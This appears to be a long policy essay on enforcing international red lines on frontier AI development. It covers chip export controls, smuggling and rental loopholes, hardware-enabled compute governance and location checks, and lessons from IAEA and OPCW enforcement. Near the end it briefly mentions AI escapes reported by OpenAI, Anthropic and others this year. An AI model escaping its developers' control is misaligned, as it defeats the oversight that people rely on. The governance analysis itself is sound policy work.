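The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on tools in 2023. The American rules of October 2023 covered more equipment, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch controls, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) explains that a further rule in September 2024 aligned some chip and quantum controls with those of partner countries.

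Washington has also used pressure. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) describes how officials extended these rules to more foreign-made items in December 2024 and tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory.

The allies still disagree about older machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, but ASML sells less advanced ones there and expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would compel allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs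 on Nvidia, chip sales* that American officials would first negotiate with the allies and then impose controls on their companies anyway.

All these controls serve national advantage, and none enforces a shared red line. The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A Chinese company can't regain access by promising not to build a forbidden model, and the controls let American companies train models of any size. The controls are good evidence of how well a few countries can deny chips to another, but they provide little evidence about whether denial would make a government obey an agreed rule.

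### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, enough for three of the hidden 10,000-chip sites discussed earlier. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in the article that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

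Nobody has a reliable total for the number of AI chips smuggled into China. In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of chips along Southeast Asian trade routes, but also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

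Chinese companies could also rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, responded with a rule on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, anywhere in the world. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly 12 per cent of what GPT-4's training took.

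The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre needs permission to start serving a Chinese company above the limit. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, the president of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". This comment suggests that renting had mattered a good deal.

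The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. These suggest that the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The patterns can indicate the type of chip but not its location, so the developers may have rented chips abroad. An inspectorate could use the same method to catch violations, but only after a developer has published the model.

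### China's own chips and the reversals of 2026

China makes far fewer advanced chips than it wants. Its three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They grew, with SMIC's sales rising by 20 per cent in that quarter, but much of the new demand was for advanced chips that TSMC makes. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

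In January 2026, his office began to consider sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China case by case. The conditions included a 25 per cent tariff, tests by an independent laboratory, and a cap on exports to China at half the number shipped to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May.

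The Chinese government then held up many of the deliveries because it wanted companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reports. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Withholding chips puts little pressure on a government that doesn't want its companies to buy them.

Congress may soon tighten the controls again. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell for at least 18 months. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, according to Eastland. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

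### Making delivery depend on compliance

Countries that supply AI chips could enforce a red line by selling only to buyers that comply with it. The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025. It would have let close allies buy almost freely, barred sales to countries under arms embargoes, and set national quotas for dozens of others, such as India and Poland. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that a company from a country with a quota could have bought more than six times that quota if it earned a security certificate. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it last month, so it provides no evidence about how buyers would have behaved.

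Under an agreement on red lines, complying states could receive their chips in quarterly instalments. If a state refused an inspection or couldn't explain missing chips, the suppliers would halve its next instalment. If inspectors confirmed a breach and the state didn't end it, the suppliers would stop deliveries. They would resume deliveries once inspectors verified that the forbidden work had stopped.

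Small instalments matter because a buyer can stockpile chips. If leading clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, a state that has received a year's chips in advance won't fall behind until the year is over. With quarterly instalments, it has at most three months' supply.

Suppliers could also limit harm to bystanders by continuing to fill small orders from hospitals and universities. They would have to cap the total number of chips in these orders, because a government could assemble a 10,000-chip cluster from a hundred orders of 100 chips each.

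### What a year without chips does

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that the performance of leading AI clusters had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a state's best cluster matches the frontier when chip deliveries stop, and its computing power stays fixed after that. If the frontier keeps growing at the same rate, the state will have 40 per cent of the frontier's computing power a year later. In general, if the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a state cut off for t years falls to 1/gᵗ of it.

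The table also shows a partial suspension, in which the state still gets half the chips it would have needed to keep up. The last column uses a faster growth rate, 3.3-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the world's total AI computing capacity.

| Length of suspension | No deliveries, 2.5-fold growth | Half the deliveries, 2.5-fold growth | No deliveries, 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
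| 6 months | 63% | 82% | 55% |
| 1 year | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 years | 16% | 58% | 9% |
| 3 years | 6% | 53% | 3% |

If suppliers suspended all chip sales to a state that makes or smuggles half the chips it needs, that state would still do as well as the third column shows. The suppliers could therefore never push it much below half the frontier.

The state can still do everything that its existing chips allow, including the forbidden work. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, its 100 units will do as much after a year as 300 would have done when deliveries stopped. The state could therefore train more dangerous AI over time, even while falling behind its rivals.

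Suspending a government's supply of AI chips is a strong response if it crossed a red line to gain a lead over its rivals, because the suspension takes away that lead. It would do little to stop a state from training a model that can design a pathogen if the state already has enough chips to do so.

Restoring deliveries doesn't immediately close the gap. After six months without chips, the state in the example has 100 units and the frontier is at 158. If the state then receives as many chips as the leaders add to their own clusters, it will be at 85 per cent of the frontier a year later. For it to catch up fully, suppliers would also have to deliver the chips they had withheld. They could promise to do so if the state ended its breach within, say, three months, which would give it a reason to act quickly.

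### Chips that prove compliance or refuse forbidden work

Suppliers could restrict chips they had already delivered if enforcement mechanisms were built into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such hardware, called flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. The device would disable itself if someone tried to open it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as still conceptual.

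The small processor could support two kinds of agreement. In a *verification-based* agreement, it only produces proof of what the chip has done, such as a signed statement that no training run went above 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner can still break the rule but can't hide it, so other governments need a penalty ready. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the processor stops the chip when a run reaches the limit. This also prevents accidental breaches and works against a government that no penalty would deter.

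Neither version can work by measuring each chip separately. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip would contribute only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need more than 3,000 chips over that period. The small processors would have to identify which chips were working together and add up their work. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes encrypted clusters.

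Making chips refuse forbidden work is much harder to negotiate because someone has to write the rules and change them as AI develops. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider requiring either every designated approver or a large majority of members to accept an update. Updates would eventually expire so that nobody could stay on an old version indefinitely, and a baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback.

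*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends developing simpler mechanisms in the meantime. One is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. If licences lasted three months, suppliers could stop a violator's existing clusters by not renewing their licences. This would remove the main weakness of withholding new chips, but also give suppliers a great deal of power.

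### Could rivals trust the same hardware?

Aarne and Petrie also doubt that commercial chips are secure, partly because manufacturers rush to release them. A supplier might also deliberately build in a weakness. They note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards.

Their preferred remedies are an open design that experts from all sides review, or a new one that rival countries develop together. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own supervising processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. The blocs could even nest their enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think it would be acceptable for security costs to rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, an extra $1,500 for a $30,000 chip.

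Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one device in a thousand. The chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices would then be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices and 95 per cent for 3,000. This is fairly good protection against a forbidden training run, which needs thousands of chips. But a thief trying to copy a finished model out of the system may need only one compromised device, and the tests would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

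Older chips are a more immediate problem because they lack these devices. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has a device, the older chips' share of computing power will fall to 30 per cent after a year and 9 per cent after two. But they will still be able to train any model they can train today. Aarne and Petrie want owners to register older chips, and think ordinary consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. Engineers might also add the devices to the largest existing clusters.

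### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to being used. In the method that Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so a chip can't seem closer than it is unless someone steals its identity key.

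A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, or its owner may have unplugged it. Inspectors would have to visit, and suppliers could refuse further sales to any customer with too many unresponsive chips.

Nvidia has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, and announced on 30 November that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but that is only about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia hasn't disclosed a penalty for customers who don't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic proof works on Blackwell and newer chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Knowing a chip's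 location also doesn't reveal who is using it.

The Chip Security Act would turn such checks into law. A House committee passed a version 42–0 in March, but it didn't require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The version now headed for the defence bill is stricter. Eastland reports that it would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that argument is harder to make now that Nvidia requires tracking from some of its own customers.

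The US Senate has also passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A whistleblower would receive at least $10 million from a $100 million fine, which might tempt an employee of a shell company to come forward.

Buyers may see these measures as surveillance. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shut-off features, and Nvidia denied that they had backdoors. Engineers can limit what the checks reveal. A delay measurement gives only a rough distance, and a flexHEG could report that a rule was kept without disclosing the code or data. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that customers can inspect Fleet Intelligence's code and that it cannot disable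 a chip. These are good answers for a tool that only observes, but a chip that enforces rules is more worrying because a government could use the same mechanism to stop its own citizens from running software it dislikes.

### The power of suppliers and the search for substitutes

A country that depends on foreign chips has to trust that its suppliers will cut it off only if it breaks the agreement. The reversals in American policy on sales to China in 2026 gave little reason for such trust, because they came with lobbying, a presidential deal and a corporate scandal, none of which had to do with whether China had crossed a red line. The agreement would therefore have to state which findings allow a suspension, let someone other than the suppliers make those findings, and restore deliveries automatically when the breach ends.

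It is also unclear who would cut off the United States. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could, since American companies rely on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. But Taiwan depends on American military support, and the Netherlands is in NATO. A supply agreement would probably bind American developers only if they used the same rule-enforcing chips as everyone else.

Cutting off a country's chips, or threatening to, also encourages it to build its own chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Supporters of the controls can reply that China wanted an independent chip industry well before 2022, and that catching up with ASML takes many years even with generous funding.

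An agreement could reduce this incentive by offering any state that complies a reliable supply of better chips, which the present controls don't offer. It could also bring in new chipmakers as suppliers, with the same duties and a say in suspensions. China might still prefer to pay more for inferior chips that nobody can withhold.

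## An international inspectorate backed by the Security Council

If suppliers are to withhold chips only from states that break an agreement, another body has to decide which states have broken it. Politicians and AI executives most often suggest a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can then order sanctions.

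### Who is asking for an agency

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, Just Security reports. The 22 political leaders who called for mandatory testing in September were slightly more specific. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders don't say in the text what the states should do once they have met.

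Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would also prefer a body of that kind inside the UN system but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. More than 30 countries now back the call, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

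Two days after the launch, the Security Council met to discuss AI. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told its members they faced a threat none of them could contain alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before the meeting, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador called for stronger rules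 and emergency response mechanisms, which falls short of endorsing an agency.

Other writers focus on what inspectors would do. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) proposes placing UN technical staff inside AI laboratories, as the IAEA has done in nuclear plants. Britain and the United States already test new models by agreement with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should lack the same assurance. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

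### From a declaration to a Security Council resolution

The IAEA's best-known work is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must sign an inspection agreement with the agency.

A country first declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Inspectors then visit to weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a first bomb needs. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within a month.

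Places a country hasn't declared are harder to check. Under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension that the agency introduced in 1997, inspectors can visit many more locations at 24 hours' notice. The agency can also ask for a "special inspection" anywhere if it has doubts, but it can't force its way in.

When inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), 13 hold seats because of their nuclear capability and the agency's general conference elects the other 22. The Board decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, and no country has a veto. It can cut off technical help and recommend that the general conference suspend the violator's privileges, but its main power is to refer the case to the Security Council.

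The Council can act only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council determines that there is a threat to peace, it can order a trade embargo or asset freezes, or authorise force. These orders override other treaties, including trade agreements. The limits on countermeasures don't apply to them, so the Council decides how severe a response should be. It has sometimes judged badly, as with its near-total embargo on Iraq in the 1990s, which caused great hardship among civilians. It has mostly used narrower sanctions since.

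### North Korea: 13 years from finding to sanctions

North Korea began admitting inspectors in 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on a single occasion in 1990. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium at least three times. American satellite images also showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared.

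The agency asked for a special inspection of those sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March announced it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Council. Inspectors had shown in less than a year that the declaration was false.

The Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty, and China abstained even on that. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea to freeze its plutonium programme. When the freeze collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and completed its withdrawal. The Board referred the case to the Council again in February 2003, but China opposed even a critical statement.

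The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first finding. For the next decade the Council was fairly united and made the sanctions much heavier. That unity ended in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed further measures. In March 2024 Russia, which by then was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, used its veto to close down the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

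The freeze delayed the bomb by several years, but the delay came from a bargain between two governments, and the Council contributed little to it.

### Iran and the sanctions that no veto could stop

An Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. Over the next year, inspectors confirmed that Iran had long hidden enrichment work. The Board waited while European governments negotiated, then found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and added three more rounds by 2010.

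In 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and thorough inspections in return for relief from the sanctions. The negotiators foresaw that if Iran cheated, Russia or China might veto any attempt to reimpose the sanctions. They therefore agreed on a mechanism known as *snapback*. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious failure to comply, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could force the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

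The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. When American officials tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council replied that the United States could no longer use the deal's procedures because it had left. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, with 19 votes for, 3 against (including Russia and China) and 11 abstentions.

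France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay them by six months also got four. The sanctions returned on 27 September, as the procedure's designers had intended, only three weeks before the procedure was due to expire.

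Its practical effect is harder to judge, because Russia and China called the move unlawful and refused to recognise the sanctions, and the United States had already been sanctioning Iran heavily on its own. Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, and the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran agreed in September to restore inspections in stages, but cancelled that agreement in November after the Board criticised Iran again.

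*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement depends largely on the preferences of individual states, and that a change of government in one powerful country can undo years of work. The paper predates snapback, but its conclusion still fits.

### Chemical weapons: an inspection nobody has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, including the permanent members of the Security Council. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watched the destruction of the declared stockpiles, more than nine-tenths of which belonged to Russia and the United States. They also routinely inspect private chemical plants, usually at two to five days' notice, and carried out about 240 of these inspections a year before the pandemic.

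If an OPCW member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in that country. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so any 11 members can ensure it goes ahead. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The state then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, and it may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers there.

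No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim to be innocent. It could also demand an inspection of the accuser in return. The United States has further weakened the threat of inspection with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse one on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

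Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but chemical attacks continued. The Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW in 2015, and two years later the investigation blamed the Syrian government for an attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the investigation's renewal.

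The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for attacks. In April 2020, investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on three days in March 2017. A year later, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first such suspension. The penalty was mild for a government that had gassed its own citizens, but Russia could not veto it.

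Russia itself has faced even fewer consequences through official channels. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the Executive Council, but that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation of the allegation.

### Inspectors have done better than the Council

The table shows how long the organisations took to act after formally establishing a breach. Syria appears twice because the IAEA's Board also found in 2011 that the country had secretly built a reactor, which Israel had destroyed in 2007. The Security Council never acted on that finding.

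| Case | Formal finding | First penalty from the UN or OPCW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, nuclear | April 1993 | Sanctions, October 2006 | 13½ years |
| Iran, nuclear | September 2005 | Sanctions, December 2006 | 15 months |
| Syria, nuclear | June 2011 | None | No penalty |
| Syria, chemical | April 2020 | Loss of voting rights, April 2021 | 1 year |
| Iran, nuclear | June 2025 | Old sanctions returned, September 2025 | 3½ months |

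The shortest delay was for a penalty that was already in place and so needed no new agreement. The chemical and nuclear cases against Syria suggest that an organisation without a veto can act when the Council can't, though it can impose only the modest penalties it controls.

Nuclear inspectors deserve only partial credit for detecting breaches. They regularly visited Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War but missed a very large secret nuclear programme. Their investigation in Iran began with a tip from an opposition group, and the one in Syria began with a building that had already been bombed. They were much better at investigating suspected breaches than at discovering them, and nobody knows how many breaches remain undetected.

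The nuclear system has had successes as well as failures. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Of those nine, only North Korea joined the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons and then built them. But alliances, cost and American pressure explain a good part of this limited spread. A *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* warns that people who want to copy the nuclear system for AI tend to exaggerate its success.

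### What carries over to AI

The most serious difficulty is that the United States and China, the two countries most able to cross a development red line, can both veto Security Council action. The nuclear system largely avoided this problem because the NPT let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Those five are the Council's permanent members, so they were enforcing a ban on other countries. An AI agency with the same arrangement could stop a medium-sized state from training a forbidden model, but would not restrict the leading laboratories.

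The chemical treaty is a more encouraging precedent because Russia and the United States let foreign inspectors watch them destroy their weapons. But both militaries had come to see little value in those weapons, while neither Washington nor Beijing thinks AI has little value. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, expects Beijing to treat any limit on powerful models as an attempt to contain China.

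AI also lacks a material as convenient for inspectors as uranium, and chips are the nearest equivalent. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes a little over 3,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, so an agency might treat that number as a "significant quantity", the term the IAEA uses for 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The world's 20 million or so frontier chips would amount to fewer than 7,000 significant quantities. The IAEA already keeps account of more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, mostly plutonium in spent fuel.

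Counting the chips looks manageable, but the number needed to train a dangerous model will fall as training methods improve, whereas the requirements for a nuclear bomb change far more slowly. If member states had to renegotiate the threshold each time, it would soon be out of date, so the agency's technical staff would need authority to lower it.

The trained model is even harder to track. A forbidden model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, which an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second can transmit in about 27 minutes. Under the chemical treaty's timetable, an accused state could keep inspectors out for five days. That is more than 200 times as long as the transfer would take, so the state could send the model abroad and erase the original before inspectors got in. The chips and perhaps the logs would remain, so inspectors could still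 learn that a large training run had taken place, but they could not remove the resulting model.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than people often assume. The OPCW inspects chemical companies and the IAEA inspects private electricity firms. In each case, a treaty binds the state, which passes a law requiring companies to let inspectors in. Industry groups helped negotiate the chemical rules, partly to protect trade secrets. Accascina thinks AI companies would have similar reasons to cooperate, because they already submit models to voluntary tests and can cite the results when someone questions their safety.

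However, a few companies would hold most of the information. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of frontier AI companies with presidents who can launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, because one executive can decide to release a model that others then use to cause harm. A state can hardly be accountable to an international agency for that decision unless it has given its own regulators the power to block it.

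The nuclear system also began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the weapon did. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has had no comparable event. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others reported this year alarmed officials in Washington but did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives, so they probably won't sustain pressure for an inspectorate by themselves.

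### Ways around the veto

An AI agency could take most decisions without the Security Council. Its board could find a breach by majority vote, as the IAEA's does, and suspend the violator's rights, as the OPCW's members did with Syria. For suspension to be a serious penalty, the violator would have to lose more than its vote at meetings, such as access to chips, foreign markets or shared research governed by the same agreement.

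Another answer is to make the penalty automatic. The founders would list the sanctions in advance, and they would begin 30 days after the board's finding unless a large majority voted to stop them. The World Trade Organization has used such a rule since 1995. A panel's ruling takes effect unless someone appeals or all members agree to reject it, and the winning member never agrees.

The less often the Council acts on the board's findings, the larger the penalty must be to deter a breach. Suppose a successful breach is worth 100 units and inspectors catch four in five early enough to stop them, so a violator can expect to gain 20 units on average. Suppose also that the board finds against nine in ten of those caught. If the Council acts on a quarter of those findings, the chance of a penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.18, and the penalty must exceed 20 / 0.18, about 111 units, to deter. If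 a penalty follows every finding automatically, the chance rises to 0.72 and 28 units are enough. A permanent member can veto its own punishment, so no penalty that depends on the Council will deter it, however large.

The Council could also copy snapback more directly by ordering AI sanctions that take effect unless it later votes to stop them. In the Iranian deal, a single participant could start the countdown. Under the same rule, one permanent member could bring AI sanctions on an innocent country by making an accusation and then vetoing the resolution that would stop the sanctions. The drafters should therefore require a finding by the inspectorate's board before the countdown can start.

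The permanent members would still have to accept such a procedure at the outset, since any of them could veto the resolution creating it. They accepted it in 2015 because Iran was the only possible target, but a general rule would expose them too. They would probably be most willing to agree before anyone is under suspicion, when each has as much reason to fear cheating by the others as to protect its own.

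The General Assembly is a weaker alternative because it can recommend sanctions by a two-thirds majority but can't order them. Since 2022 it has met within ten working days of any veto and invited the country that cast the veto to explain it.

None of this makes a powerful country obey. An international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, and Browne recalls that the Chinese foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper". In 1986 the United States lost a case that Nicaragua had brought over American support for rebels there, and it vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. If no country has a veto, the members can settle who broke the agreement, and the others are free to respond. But they must then be willing to sanction a country that may be their largest trading partner or main military ally.

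Wasil partly defends imperfect enforcement. In his view, an AI agreement should aim to hold back advanced systems only until researchers learn how to control them, so compliance that lasts 10 or 30 years before collapsing for political reasons might be good enough. This is a fair point if researchers can estimate roughly how long they need, but at present they can't.

### Starting with standards and investigations

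An agency might begin with work that no great power has much reason to veto. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes binding national laws, shared testing thresholds, compulsory incident reports and a scientific panel, with IAEA-style inspections only for the most capable systems. This would keep the inspectorate small. It would also partly answer Nabil's objection, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, that a single agency for all AI problems would be too broad to work well among such divided members.

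Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan this summer for a standards body backed by the US government and funded by the AI companies. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of testing before release, and passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how such a body would compel Chinese developers to take part. The body could still write good tests quickly, and an international agency could adopt them later.

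Incident investigation may be the better starting point, and aviation has a tested procedure for it. When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened leads the inquiry. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the plane may each send a representative. The investigators publish their findings to prevent another accident, without assigning blame. Under a similar procedure, Australia would have led the inquiry in the Medicare case, American officials would have taken part with OpenAI as their technical adviser, and other governments would have received the report.

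An agency could supply specialists to countries that have none and keep a confidential record of near misses. Because it would have no power to punish, companies and governments might tell it the truth. But it would learn only about incidents that somebody had noticed and was willing to report, and a state secretly training a forbidden model would not report itself.

The IAEA grew in this way, but slowly. Governments founded it in 1957, and it began to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries only in the 1970s. In 1997 it gained broader access to undeclared places, but only in countries that agreed. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) judged it too early to choose between a verification regime and its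 main alternatives, but found that many of the same first steps would help with all of them.

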